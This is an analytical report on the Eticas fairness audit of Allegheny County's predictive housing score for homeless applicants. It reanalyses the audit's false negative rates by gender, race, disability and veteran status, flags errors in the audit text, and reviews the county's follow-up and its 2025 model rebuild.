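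Staff can depart from the ranking at several points. If a score does not fit what an applicant has told them, Link staff can call a case conference to discuss the person individually, and may change the priority. When a unit becomes free, a county coordinator decides whom to refer. Staff try to reach that person at least three times in a day before moving on to the next name, and a person they miss stays on the list for the next vacancy. Castillo and colleagues report that the coordinator contacts people near the top in whatever order is manageable, so the offers do not follow the exact ranking. Applicants cannot opt out of the score if the county has enough records on them.

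The developers also simulated how the AHA and the VI-SPDAT would each allocate a year's vacancies under the same business rules. Of 415 places for single people, 176 would go to the same person either way. Black applicants would get 203 of the 415 under the AHA and 127 under the VI-SPDAT. Chronically homeless people would get fewer places under the AHA (242 instead of 298), as would women (123 instead of 137). Among families, by contrast, Black applicants would get fewer places under the AHA, 85 of 192 instead of 99. The developers say that the people who would lose a place had low AHA scores on average and so were at low risk. But the AHA simulation allocated places by that same score, so these people were bound to have lower scores than those who replaced them.

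### How Eticas looked for bias

Carlos Castillo of Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona did the audit with three researchers from Eticas. The county hired Eticas, but none of the audit report, the county's reply and the developers' methodology report gives the price or terms of the contract. The developers call the work an "independent ethical evaluation", but the county's web page *Allegheny Housing Assessment* lists Eticas among the partners with whom the county developed the tool.

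The auditors began by reconstructing the tool. They sent questions to the developers and interviewed Andy Halfhill, the county manager responsible for introducing it. They used the answers to write what they call an "extended model card". A model card is a short document that describes a model's purpose, data and limits. Theirs also covered the policy behind the tool and how staff would use it.

Eticas then reviewed research on homelessness to see what a good measure of need should capture. Some studies emphasise poverty and housing costs, while others emphasise trauma, broken family ties, mental illness or addiction. In a survey of 688 young people in Los Angeles, only 32% had received treatment for their mental health problems. The tool's score relies on hospital records, which don't include untreated illness, so a person who needs care and never gets it may appear healthy in the tool's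 data.

The auditors used local statistics to help decide which groups to examine. In the county's 2018 count, 51% of homeless people were Black, compared with 13% of the county's population. Men made up 63% of homeless people, and veterans were one of the largest subgroups.

The auditors used this background and the training data to list ways the tool might be biased. People who avoid hospitals, or cannot get to them, might receive low scores despite being in danger. Castillo and colleagues cite the precedent of an American hospital algorithm that gave White patients priority over sicker Black patients because it predicted spending on care instead of illness. The AHA also treats missing health data as a zero, which could hide a disability. The auditors suspected that poorer data on women would make their scores less accurate, and that the tool would underestimate the risk to young people,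 whose mental illnesses might not yet have become severe. They also asked whether it might give too much priority to people who were chronically homeless, and whether the lack of direct information on income and employment mattered.

### Preparing the data and drawing the line

The auditors tested the tool on the same 5,550 records that the developers had used to build and check it. They removed records missing race, age or sex, which left 5,023. Race was missing most often, from 488 records. They then split the remaining records into 3,829 for single people and 1,194 for people in families with children, because the two groups wait for different housing.

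Calculating a false negative rate requires a cutoff between high and low scores, and a scale from 1 to 10 has no natural one. At the developers' suggestion, the auditors counted a single person's score as high if it was 9 or 10. For families, they counted scores of 8 and above as high, except in the tests on emergency visits, where the cutoff was 7.

The auditors used Aequitas, an open-source program for comparing a model's results across groups, to make two kinds of comparison. In one, they compared the share of a group that had high scores with the share that later had each of the three events. For example, 23.0% of Black single people had a high score, while 20.4% had a mental health stay, 22.9% had frequent emergency visits and 21.7% had a jail booking. The auditors were less concerned about gaps of less than ten percentage points.

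They also compared the groups' false negative rates. Eticas calls the group with the higher rate "under-protected". Castillo and colleagues first treat a difference as strong if one group's rate is double another's, and as worrying if the higher rate belongs to an already disadvantaged group. Later in the report, they use a stricter test and call a difference problematic if the higher rate is more than 50% above the lower.

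### What the audit found

The table gives the share of each group with a high score and the group's false negative rates for mental health stays, emergency visits and jail bookings, in that order.

| Group | Singles with a high score | False negative rates, singles | Families with a high score | False negative rates, families | Eticas's risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 22.9% | 49%, 51%, 59% | 12.9% | 57%, 55%, 51% | Low |
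| Black | 23.0% | 43%, 46%, 62% | 9.6% | 52%, 64%, 68% | Low |
| Women | 19.5% | 54%, 57%, 62% | 10.7% | 57%, 62%, 61% | Medium |
| Men | 24.5% | 41%, 41%, 61% | 9.0% | 33%, 54%, 70% | Medium |
| With a disability | 24.9% | 45%, 47%, 58% | 12.1% | 54%, 58%, 59% | Low (for over-protecting chronically homeless people) |
| Without a disability | 6.1% | 71%, 80%, 90% | 3.1% | 75%, 76%, 94% | Low (same rating) |
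| Veterans | 10.0% | 60%, 58%, 79% | 15.6% | 0%, 33%, 0% | No separate rating |
| Non-veterans | 23.4% | 46%, 49%, 60% | 10.2% | 56%, 62%, 65% | No separate rating |
| Aged 18–24 | 14.1% | 52%, 57%, 72% | 8.3% | 62%, 67%, 75% | Low |
| Aged 25–46 | 25.5% | 46%, 47%, 59% | 11.1% | 56%, 60%, 60% | Low |
| Aged 47 and over | 21.6% | 46%, 49%, 61% | 9.2% | 33%, 45%, 67% | Low |

The false negative rates are high for every group of single people, partly because the cutoff is 9 and only 22% of them scored 9 or 10. Many of those who later went to hospital or jail were therefore bound to fall below it. Castillo and colleagues note that lowering the cutoff could make the tool more sensitive but would not create more housing.

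Overall, Eticas judged the tool accurate and found no significant evidence of discrimination. The auditors tried and failed to build a better model with standard software and some tuning. They gave a low rating to the risk that the three events are a poor measure of the danger of homelessness, because they found only indirect evidence of a problem.

The auditors found no large unexplained differences between the tool's results for Black and White people. Black and White single people received high scores at almost the same rate. The tool missed White single people somewhat more often for mental health stays and emergency visits, and Black single people slightly more often for jail. The results were much worse for people of other races, with false negative rates between 70% and 86% among single people. Eticas attributed this to the group's small size, as it had only 146 single people, 23 of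 whom had a mental health stay.

Gender was the only trait that received a medium rating. Among single people who later had a mental health stay, the tool gave a low score to 54% of the women and 41% of the men. For emergency visits, the rates were 57% and 41%. Eticas calculated that the women's rates were 32% and 39% higher, and found nothing in the homeless population or the training data to justify this. But in their recommendations, the auditors describe the difference as small and say only that it could become a disadvantage for women. In families, women and men were about equally likely to get a high score, although 6.8% of the women and 2.8% of the men had a mental health stay. The auditors were cautious about this comparison because only six men had one.

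The largest consistent gap was between people with and without a disability. Among single people who had a mental health stay, the tool missed 71% of those without a disability and 45% of those with one. Eticas did not consider this gap a concern because the tool favours the more vulnerable group.

Single veterans were more likely than other single people to be missed by the tool, which Eticas described as a potential bias that the county should monitor. The data included only 32 veterans in families, of whom two had a mental health stay and two had a jail booking. The false negative rate for this group was zero for both outcomes, which suggests that they were very well protected but is weak evidence with so few cases.

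The tool missed young single people more often than older ones, most clearly in its jail predictions, but the auditors did not consider the differences large. They could not assess the tool for unaccompanied children because the data contained only two people under 18.

Eticas also considered whether the tool was desirable. The county wanted to spare people distressing questions, collect less personal information and save staff time, and the auditors broadly accepted these aims. They warned that automation could make decisions harder to explain. They were also concerned that chronically homeless people, who are a priority for permanent housing, may not get a high score because the models also weigh many other things. They treated the county's housing policy as a separate matter that needed its own assessment.

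### What Eticas recommended

The audit ends with recommendations on the model, its documentation and its use. The main ones were that the county should:

- use business rules instead of the score for people under 18, and probably add a specific rule for veterans
- monitor how the whole allocation system treats women and men, and use direct data on income or employment to check for bias against poorer people
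- rebuild the model at least once a year and repeat the fairness tests, including on combinations of groups
- publish model cards and let researchers examine individual-level data under a confidentiality agreement
- explain the tool to homeless people in a form they can easily understand
- train staff continuously and ask them how satisfied they are with the tool
- record both the score and the final decision in each case
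- reconsider the cut-offs if more housing becomes available

Of these changes, recording the final decisions may help a later auditor most, because without those records nobody can tell how often staff overrule the score or which applicants benefit when they do. Eticas did not make any of the changes a condition of launch. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied that it generally agreed with the analysis.

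### The limits Eticas acknowledged

The report's cover is dated August 2020, but Castillo and colleagues finished the audit in March, five months before the AHA launched on August 28. They could test the model on old records but could not observe anyone using it. They had planned to ask the county workers who would use the tool about their training and their confidence in it, through short interviews or questionnaires. The interview with Halfhill replaced these, so what the audit reports about staff and their likely behaviour comes largely from the manager in charge of the project. The auditors also describe no interviews with homeless people, though the county held its own focus groups with some of them that winter.

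Eticas tested the score without the business rules that the county would apply to it. A single veteran with a low score might still get a unit reserved for veterans, and the audit's false negative rates do not account for such placements. The developers wrote in their methodology report that fairness also depends on how the county combines the score with its rules.

The auditors also left part of their plan unfinished. They describe the report as the first part of the assessment, and three of its hypotheses, on gender and mental health, race and disability, and age and health, are marked "Report to follow". Such combinations can matter even when the results for each characteristic look acceptable separately. In the training data, 91% of White people had a recorded disability, compared with 81% of Black people, and the tool is much more likely to miss people without a recorded disability.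 If the county's records overlook disabilities more often among Black people, some of them could lose priority.

Eticas promised an intersectional analysis, which compares people by more than one trait at a time. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' web page on the AHA, *Homelessness Predictive Risk Model for Allegheny County, US*, lists one independent review and no second report from Eticas. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023, since updated), the county has since rebuilt the tool with a different method, 18,008 assessments and a fourth predicted outcome, homelessness. A follow-up on the audited version would therefore be mainly of historical interest.

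## Do the audit's numbers support its conclusions?

Castillo and colleagues judged the tool accurate and found no significant evidence of discrimination. They also reported how many people in each group had each event and what share of those people the tool had scored as low risk. Readers can use these figures to work out the size of the gaps between groups, how many people they affect and whether chance could explain them.

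### The gap between women and men

Among single people, 315 women and 495 men had a mental health inpatient stay within a year. The tool missed 54% of the women (about 170) and 41% of the men (about 203), a gap of 13 percentage points. Luck alone can produce a gap, so statisticians put a 95% interval around it, using a method that captures the true gap in about 95 of every 100 samples:

gap ± 1.96 × √(m₁(1 − m₁) ÷ n₁ + m₂(1 − m₂) ÷ n₂)

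Here m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' false negative rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who had the event. The term for women is 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 315 = 0.00079, and the term for men is 0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 495 = 0.00049. The square root of their sum is 0.036, and 1.96 times that is 0.07, or 7 points. The interval therefore runs from 6 to 20 points.

The gap is wider for frequent emergency visits. The tool missed 57% of 447 women and 41% of 469 men, a difference of 16 points (interval 10 to 22). For jail bookings, the rates are 62% and 61%, a negligible difference.

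In their discussion, Castillo and colleagues describe women as "slightly (less than 10 percentage points)" more likely to be missed, but the rates in their tables differ by 13 and 16 points. The 10-point figure may come from their other comparison, between the share of a group with high scores and the share that had the event, where the differences for both sexes were below 10 points. If the tool had missed women at the same rate as men, about 41 more women with a mental health stay would have had a high score, as would about 72 more with frequent emergency visits. Some women may be in both counts.

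These intervals are a little too narrow, because some people appear in the data more than once. Castillo and colleagues call the records "unique individuals", but according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics, which developed the tool, its 5,531 assessments came from 4,350 people. Still, the first interval would have to be nearly twice as wide to include zero, and this many repeats could hardly widen it that much. The audit also compares 54 pairs of groups across five traits, three events and two types of household, so two or three gaps would probably pass a 95% test by chance. The two gender gaps are large enough to remain significant after a strict correction for this.

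The conflict between fairness criteria does not justify the gap in emergency visits either, because the group with more need would normally get more high scores. Frequent emergency visits were more common among single women (28%) than single men (21%), but a smaller share of the women had a high score (19.5%, compared with 24.5% of the men).

Women made up 51% of the records, so the way the tool adds up its points is a more likely cause of the gap than the lack of data on women that Eticas had suspected. Jail risk supplies up to 5 of the 15 points, and 25% of single men had a jail booking, compared with 14% of single women. If a man and a woman are equally likely to need hospital care, the man will often have more points for jail and so a higher total. In the audit's tables, about 62% of the 309 high-scoring women had frequent emergency visits and 28% had a jail booking, compared with 50%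 and 39% of the 550 high-scoring men. These figures fit this explanation but do not prove it. If it is right, better data on women would not close the gap, and the county would have to give jail risk less weight.

### The audit's tests for a large gap

Castillo and colleagues first define a gap as strong if one group's false negative rate is at least double another's. Because a rate can't exceed 100%, no gap can meet this test when the lower rate is above 50%. For jail bookings among single people, every group's rate was at least 58%. Even if the tool had missed all 225 women who had a booking, their rate of 100% would have been less than double the men's 61%.

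The size of the disparity also depends on whether one counts the people the tool missed or the people it caught. Among single people with a jail booking, the tool missed 90% of those without a disability and 58% of those with one, a ratio of about 1.6. By the same figures, it caught 10% of the first group and 42% of the second, a ratio of more than four.

Later in the audit, a gap counts as problematic if the higher rate is more than 50% above the lower. The table shows this rule applied to some of the main comparisons, using the audit's rounded rates, with the higher rate first in each row.

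| Comparison | People with the event | Missed | Gap in points (95% interval) | Increase over the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singles, mental health: women and men | 315, 495 | 54%, 41% | 13 (6 to 20) | 32% |
| Singles, emergency: women and men | 447, 469 | 57%, 41% | 16 (10 to 22) | 39% |
| Singles, mental health: without and with a disability | 35, 775 | 71%, 45% | 26 (11 to 41) | 58% |
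| Singles, emergency: without and with a disability | 50, 866 | 80%, 47% | 33 (21 to 45) | 70% |
| Singles, jail: without and with a disability | 86, 690 | 90%, 58% | 32 (25 to 39) | 55% |
| Singles, jail: veterans and others | 43, 733 | 79%, 60% | 19 (6 to 32) | 32% |
| Singles, jail: Black and White | 441, 310 | 62%, 59% | 3 (−4 to 10) | 5% |
| Singles, emergency: other races and Black | 22, 465 | 86%, 46% | 40 (25 to 55) | 87% |
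| Families, jail: Black and White | 72, 35 | 68%, 51% | 17 (−3 to 37) | 33% |

All three disability gaps among single people exceed 50% when calculated as in the table, by dividing by the lower rate. Castillo and colleagues use that method for the gender gap, but they give the largest disability gap as 35%. They may have switched to dividing by the higher rate, which gives 37%, 41% and 36%. For families they divide by the lower rate again and report a disability gap of 59% for jail, but shortly afterwards they write that only veterans in families reach 50%.

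Their other test is weaker still, because it compares the share of a group with high scores to the share that had an event, without checking whether the high scores went to the right people. Suppose the county had given high scores to 22% of single people by lottery. About 22% of women, men, Black people and White people would then have had a high score. The events affected between 14% and 28% of each group, so every difference would have been below 10 points and the lottery would have passed on both race and gender.

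### Errors in the text

The audit's text gives the false negative rate for White single people with a jail booking as 52%, but its table gives 59%. The 59% figure is correct because it matches the results by sex, which imply that the tool missed 0.62 × 225 + 0.61 × 551, or about 476 people. Adding up the racial groups gives the same total with 59%, but only 455 with 52%. The wrong figure widened the gap between Black and White people from 3 percentage points to 10, which made the tool look worse than it was.

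Other passages contradict the audit's tables. Castillo and colleagues write that for emergency visits the tool seems to over-protect people without disabilities, but it missed them 80% of the time. They name 25- to 46-year-olds as the group least protected in the mental health results, but the miss rate for that group was 46%, compared with 52% for people aged 18 to 24. In the section on families, they describe veterans as more likely to be missed for mental health stays, but the veterans' miss rate in the adjacent table is zero. They also say they computed confidence intervals, but the audit contains none.

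Most of these mistakes do not affect the main conclusions, but they suggest that nobody checked the text against the tables before the county published the audit. The tables are a better source than the text for how a group fared.

### Groups too small to judge

Two veterans in families had a mental health stay, and the tool gave both a high score. It missed 56% of other people in families who had one. If it missed veterans as often, it would still give both a high score about one time in five (0.44 × 0.44 = 19%). The result is therefore not evidence that the tool protects veterans in families well, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services welcomed it as showing that this group is "overprotected". Eticas recommended a special rule for veterans because the results for singles and families were inconsistent, but that inconsistency depends on only two mental health stays, two jail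 bookings and three people with frequent emergency visits. The case for monitoring single veterans is somewhat stronger. The tool missed about 34 of the 43 who had a jail booking, although a gap of that size could be one of the few expected by chance among 54 comparisons.

The audit may have had too few cases to detect a real disadvantage for Black families. Among people in families who had a jail booking, the tool missed about 49 of the 72 Black people and 18 of the 35 White people. The interval around this 17-point gap runs from 3 points in favour of Black families to 37 points against them. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of that size, the auditors would have needed about 130 people with a booking in each group. Black and White people in families had jail bookings at almost the same rate (9.2% and 9.4%), but 9.6% of the Black people and 12.9% of the White people had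 a high score, a difference that could also be due to chance. The developers' simulation is consistent with a disadvantage, since Black families received fewer places in it under the new tool than under the old questionnaire.

Castillo and colleagues attribute the high false negative rates for people of other races to the group's small size. A small group makes a rate less certain, but it doesn't tend to raise it. The tool missed about 19 of the 22 single people in this group who had frequent emergency visits. If it had missed them as often as it missed single people overall, a result that bad would occur in roughly one of every 3,500 samples. Their false negative rates for mental health stays and jail were also the highest of any racial group, so chance is a poor explanation. The tables cannot show who was affected, because the label covers several populations, including Native American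 and biracial people.

*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) summarises the audit as finding that the models worked consistently across racial groups. One of the tool's developers co-wrote the study. The summary is fair for Black and White single people, because none of the three gaps between them is larger than 6 points and all three intervals include zero. It claims too much for families, and it is wrong about people of other races.

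### What "accurate" means in the audit

Castillo and colleagues call the model accurate because standard software, with some tuning, did not produce a better one. This shows that the developers made good use of their data, but the predictions could still be poor, since no model can predict well from data that contain little information about the outcome. The developers could not improve on their best model of long-term homelessness either, and they abandoned it partly because it was not accurate enough.

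The audit doesn't give an AUC for the tool, name the standard software or report how well the rival models did. However, its tables contain enough data to calculate a simple measure. The tool gave a high score to 859 of 3,829 single people, or 22%. Those 859 included about 54% of the people who had a mental health stay, 51% of those with frequent emergency visits and 39% of those with a jail booking. Choosing 859 people at random would have caught about 22% of each group. The tool is therefore much better than chance, but it misses about half the people it is meant to find.

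These figures also depend on the cutoff of 9. In January 2026, Allegheny County wrote that single people with a score of 10 were the most likely to be assigned housing. In the developers' test records, which include families, people with a 10 made up 27% of those who had a mental health stay, 21% of those with frequent emergency visits and 17% of those with a jail booking. Most people who had these outcomes but scored below 10 would have had little prospect of housing, and there were too few places for any scoring method to change that for all of them. Eticas did not report whether the gaps between groups were larger or smaller at other cutoffs.

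The county was choosing between this tool and the VI-SPDAT questionnaire, which Eticas did not test. The evidence that the new score predicts harm better comes from the developers' own comparison of AUCs. The difference is large enough to support the county's decision on grounds of overall accuracy. The developers did not publish the same comparison for each group, so it remains possible that the new tool helped men more than women.

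### Testing on records the model had learned from

A model usually does better on the records used to train it than on new ones, because it picks up some patterns that exist only in those records. Developers therefore set some records aside for testing. The Centre for Social Data Analytics trained its models on 3,805 records and kept 1,726 for testing. Eticas tested 5,023 records. Even if these included all 1,726 test records, about two-thirds of the records in the audit had been used for training. The two organisations may have used slightly different versions of the data, but the totals are so close that this can hardly change the result. Castillo and colleagues do not mention separating the training records from the test records.

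The false negative rates in the audit are therefore probably somewhat too low. The error may be small, because the lasso removed most of the predictors, which limits how much a model can memorise. The developers also report an AUC of 71% to 83% on the test records and, elsewhere, 74% to 84% without specifying the records. If the second range covers all the data, the model did only slightly better on records it was trained on. The overlap's effect on the gaps between groups is harder to judge, particularly for small groups.

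Using only the test records would have left a third as many people, and the interval around the 13-point gender gap in mental health stays would have widened to about 0 to 26 points. Cross-validation avoids this problem by scoring every record with a model that was not trained on it. The analyst trains the model on most of the records, scores the rest, and repeats the process with a different part left out each time. The county used this method when it tested its 2026 update. Eticas had the predictors and outcomes and was already building its own models, so it could probably have done the same.

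### Hospital and jail records as a measure of need

Every false negative rate in the audit covers only people who had a recorded event. The audit counts someone who needed a hospital but never reached one as having no need, so it does not count a low score for that person as a false negative. The developers themselves warned that people without transport may be less likely to get to an emergency room, so the people who do reach one may be in less danger than some who do not.

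The best-known example of this problem is the hospital algorithm that Castillo and colleagues cite, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. The algorithm based patients' scores on predicted spending. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, Black patients' scores were too low. Comparing the algorithm's predictions with actual costs would not have revealed the fault, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Obermeyer's team found the fault by comparing the scores with a separate measure, the patients' actual illnesses.

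Eticas had no such measure. It noted that people at high risk might not use hospitals or go to jail, but rated this possibility as a low risk, partly because differences between groups' rates were small. But it calculated those rates from the same hospital and jail records, so any of a group's needs missing from the records would also be missing from the rates. The low rating therefore has little support.

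The hypothesis was also about homelessness, which the tool was not built to predict, and Eticas made no test of whether high scorers stayed homeless. (The county later put the earlier version's AUC for homelessness at 0.54, barely better than guessing.)

Most of the hospital records come from Medicaid, the public health insurance for low-income people. In 2020 the developers wrote that more than 90% of the people in the homelessness system either had Medicaid or were uninsured, which suggests that few hospital stays would be missing. But the county reported in 2026 that in 24% of its newer assessments, the person was not enrolled in Medicaid that year. The county left those people out when it trained the hospital models because it could not observe their outcomes.

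Veterans may be one group with hospital stays missing from the county's data, since many can use hospitals run by the federal Department of Veterans Affairs. Among single people, 10% of veterans and 22% of others had a recorded mental health stay. Castillo and colleagues treated such differences as a sign that veterans had these problems less often, but missing records may explain some of the gap.

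Missing records could also explain the poor results for people of other races. In the county's newer data, Medicaid enrolment covers 82% of assessments for Black people, 79% for White people and only 16% for people of other races. The tool treats missing health data as zero, which would tend to give this last group low scores. The racial categories in the two datasets may not match exactly, so another auditor would need to test this explanation.

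The direction of any bias between Black and White people is uncertain. Eticas was concerned that the county might have less health information on Black people. Cheng and colleagues later found that White clients had thinner records, and that staff were about twice as likely to use the alternative questions for them. This makes a simple repeat of the hospital case less likely, but Black people could still need care more often than their records show.

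Housing may have distorted the count as well. Of the developers' 1,726 test records, 385 were for people who later received longer-term housing. If a home kept someone out of hospital, the audit counts that person as never having been at risk. The developers found almost the same overall accuracy when they excluded these people, but they gave no results by group. White clients received services at a higher rate under the old questionnaire, so the distortion may have differed between groups.

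Deaths would have been a more direct measure of harm, and the developers used them to check the score as a whole, but only about 1.5% of the adults (about 80 people) died within a year, too few to compare most groups. Eticas could have asked for a review of individual case files or interviewed people with low scores about their health. Either would have given it some evidence from outside the records that produced the score.

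### The case for Eticas's reading

The audit's lenient view of the disability gap is reasonable. Under federal rules, someone must have a disability to count as chronically homeless, and the county gives chronically homeless people priority. Single people with a disability were also far more likely than those without one to have had mental health stays (23% compared with 7%) and frequent emergency visits (26% compared with 10%). Giving them more high scores fits the county's priorities, and the tables show no sign that the tool puts disabled people at a disadvantage.

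This defence is weaker for jail bookings, which affected 21% of single people with a disability and 17% of those without. The need was similar, yet the tool missed about 77 of the 86 people without a disability who had a booking. The county's business rules already favour chronically homeless people, so the score does not need to be less accurate for everyone else. The disability data are also self-reported. The tool missed about 25 of the 35 single people who reported no disability and then had a mental health stay, and some of them may have had a disability they did not know about or want to disclose.

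Eticas did warn about gender. It gave the risk its only medium rating, told the county to monitor the results and published the tables that show the size of the gap. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services answered that its business rules left a "slight disadvantage", mainly for single women. But that is the group in which Eticas found the gap. In the developers' simulation, which applied the business rules to a later set of applicants, women received 30% of the places for single people. In the audit's data, women made up 39% of the single people with a mental health stay, 49% of those with frequent emergency visits and 29% of those with a jail booking.

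Whether this amounts to discrimination depends on the threshold. Eticas looked for a large disadvantage to an already disadvantaged group, and increases of 32% and 39% are below its limit of 50%. The tool would have failed for women under the American employment guideline, which sets a minimum ratio of 0.80. Among single people with a mental health stay, it identified 46% of the women and 59% of the men, a ratio of 0.78, and for emergency visits the ratio was 0.73. That guideline was not written for housing, and Eticas did not have to use it. But Castillo and colleagues give no reason for choosing 50%, and their finding on women depends on that choice.

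## What did the county do with the findings?

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services responded to Eticas in a five-page document dated August 2020, the month the housing score went live. The department promised to act on most of the recommendations. The table compares those promises with what the county had made public by 2026.

| Eticas's recommendation | The county's reply in 2020 | Public record by 2026 |
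|---|---|---|
| Keep people under 18 out of the score | Agreed, because the child welfare system serves them | No action needed |
| Add a rule for veterans | Relied on existing rules and promised monitoring | No results |
| Watch how the system treats women | Promised regular reports on error rates by gender | No error rates by gender |
| Check for bias against poorer people | Promised monitoring by income and employment | No results |
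| Repeat the fairness tests, including on combinations of groups | Promised checks at least monthly, without mentioning combinations | No results |
| Rebuild the model at least once a year | Promised yearly rebuilds | Rebuilds in November 2020 and August 2025 |
| Publish model cards and share data | Promised data for an evaluator and openness to other researchers | A summary page on the model, and data for at least one study |
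| Explain the tool to homeless people | Strongly agreed | A public FAQ document |
| Train staff and measure satisfaction | Had trained staff, and planned to measure satisfaction in 2021 | No satisfaction results |
| Record scores and final decisions | No answer | The county holds data on both |

The county did not adopt the new rule for veterans. It pointed to the housing units reserved for them and to the rule that breaks ties in their favor. That rule does little for veterans whose scores are too low to tie with anyone near the top, which was the problem Eticas had found among single people.

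Under the heading on race, the county mistakenly copied its answer on age, welcoming the absence of notable disparities "across different age groups". Its reply therefore does not address the findings on race.

The county was more specific about gender. The developers at Auckland University of Technology would track false negative and false positive rates for women and men and report them regularly. The county and the developers would also review fairness data at least once a month. They would fix urgent problems immediately, by changing the tool or the business rules, and leave minor ones for the yearly rebuild.

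These reviews may have taken place, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists no monitoring report among the publications on its web page. In its January 2026 FAQ, the department describes daily automated checks for unusual data and scores. If a score looks even slightly odd, the system holds it back until a person has checked it. Staff also compare scores with later outcomes. These are useful protections against a broken data feed, but the county mentions no routine comparison of error rates between women and men.

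### The evaluation planned for 2021

The county also planned to invite bids in 2021 for two outside studies. A process evaluation would examine how staff used the tool and what they and their clients thought of it, and an impact evaluation would examine the tool's effects. Eticas could do neither, because it finished its audit before the launch. In the methodology report that Allegheny County (2020) published in September, the developers called their model preliminary and expected the outside evaluation to guide later changes.

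No such evaluation appears in the county's list of publications. As late as August 2026, Allegheny County still had a web page saying that the request for bids would go out "in early 2021" and that the county would report the results. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, the developers' research centre, also describes the evaluation as a plan. The county may have dropped the idea, or commissioned a study and not published it.

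Several other promises depended on this one. The evaluation was to collect the data on staff and client satisfaction, and the evaluator was to receive individual-level records. The county has published an outside evaluation of another tool, its child welfare score. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) examined whether the score led call screeners to refer more of the higher-risk children for investigation, and whether later referrals and removals from home fell.

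### Which version did Eticas audit?

| Version | In use | Assessments in the training data | Events predicted | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch version | August 28 to November 2020 | About 5,550 | 3 | Eticas, on this version or one very close to it |
| First rebuild | November 2020 to August 2025 | 9,213 | 3 | None on the county's list |
| Second rebuild | Since August 2025 | 18,008 | 4 | Two named reviewers, no published findings |

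The county used the version that Eticas tested for about three months, then rebuilt the tool to add data and restore accuracy lost during the pandemic. According to Allegheny County, the second version was trained on records ending in September 2019, so in mid-2025 the county was still ranking people using pre-pandemic patterns.

The first rebuild predicted the same three events, and the county did not change how it turned risks into points until 2025, so Eticas's concerns about missing health records and about women still applied. The false negative rates Eticas reported no longer applied, because a model with new data and new weights makes different mistakes.

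### How the 2025 version works

The score becomes harder to update if the housing programme succeeds. If the county houses people with high scores and this keeps them out of jail, a model trained on their records would treat their risk factors as harmless. The county anticipated this problem in its 2020 reply and asked the developers to be vigilant about it.

Allegheny County's staff dealt with it in two steps. They first trained the models only on people who had not received permanent supportive housing or rapid rehousing, so that each model would estimate what happens to someone without help. But the people left over were at lower risk than those the county had housed. The staff therefore gave more weight to people who resembled the housed ones, a method called inverse propensity weighting. If e is a person's estimated chance of getting housing, the usual weight for someone who did not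 get it is

weight = 1 ÷ (1 − e)

Suppose ten applicants each have a 50% chance and five of them get housing. The other five count twice each and so stand in for all ten. If the chance is only 10%, nine of the ten remain and each counts about 1.1 times. (In its summary, the county describes the weights as inversely proportional to the chance of getting housing, which would do the reverse. Its fuller explanation fits the formula.)

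A separate model estimated e from the year, the person's scores, chronic homelessness, membership of a priority group and the caseworker. In the tenth of cases with the highest estimated chance, 56% of people got housing, which left many similar people without it to learn from. The method fails if people who got housing differ from those who didn't in some way that this model leaves out. Cheng and colleagues note that people sometimes miss or turn down an offer because they are in hospital or jail. Those people stay in the training data as unhoused, and their records could make the risk of going without housing look higher than it is.

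For each of the four events, the lasso selected the useful predictors, and a random forest then made the prediction. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Each tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions about their records. Unlike the earlier regression, the forest can pick up combinations, such as a diagnosis that matters only for people who have also been in jail.

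The fourth event is homelessness, which the county defines as any use of a shelter or contact with street outreach in the 12 months after the assessment. Homelessness risk makes up half of the score. A person in the riskiest of the 20 groups for homelessness gets 15 points, but still gets only 5 for being in the riskiest group for any other event. The hypothetical applicant above, who had 9 points out of 15 for hospital, emergency room and jail risk, would now have 24 out of 30 with the highest homelessness risk and 9 out of 30 with the lowest.

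The update was better at predicting homelessness and about as good as before at most of the rest.

| Event | AUC before | AUC after | People scoring 8 to 10 who had the event, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health inpatient stay | 0.66 | 0.71 | 15% | 17% |
| Four or more emergency visits | 0.68 | 0.66 | 34% | 34% |
| Jail booking | 0.73 | 0.72 | 28% | 28% |
| Homelessness | 0.54 | 0.68 | 41% | 56% |

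The county also scored new applicants with both versions from March to May 2025, before the switch. Of the people who got a 10 from the new version, 19% used a shelter or met an outreach worker within two weeks, compared with 15% of those who got a 10 from the old one and 8% of all applicants. This is good evidence because the new version was not trained on these applicants' records.

### Who checked the new version?

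County employees built the 2025 version and now maintain it. Their report names two reviewers, Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology and Bryan Wilder of Carnegie Mellon University. Vaithianathan led the development of the original tool, so she is not a third party in the sense used here. Wilder may be one, but the county has published no findings from either of them.

A thorough outside review would have had to settle whether the tool now uses race. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services writes in the January 2026 FAQ that the data include age and gender "but not race". However, a county methodology report from the same month describes 30 candidate demographic features as covering "age, sex, race, ethnicity, education and year of birth", and the homelessness model kept 29 of them. If that description is right, and race and ethnicity are separate features, the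 model must use at least one of the two.

The description may be careless, or the FAQ may be out of date. The question cannot be answered from the audit, because the version Eticas examined did not use race. The answer matters legally as well as statistically, because federal civil rights laws apply to these housing programmes, according to Castillo and colleagues.

### The audit's low rating for homelessness

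Eticas rated the risk that the tool failed to measure future homelessness as low, yet the county later put the AUC of the tool's first rebuild at only 0.54 for that outcome. The audited version predicted the same three events as the rebuild, and there is no obvious reason why it would have done much better.

For five years, the county gave out housing using the old score, which only weakly predicted who would otherwise stay homeless. About 41% of people with scores of 8 to 10 became homeless within a year, compared with 32% of all applicants.

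The developers chose the three events as signs of serious harm, but the county's aim was broader. Castillo and colleagues quote a 2019 statement of the tool's principles that gives priority to people at the highest risk of harm who also face a "heightened risk that they will continue to be homeless" without support. That statement alone was a reason to test whether people with high scores stayed homeless, but Eticas did not test this.

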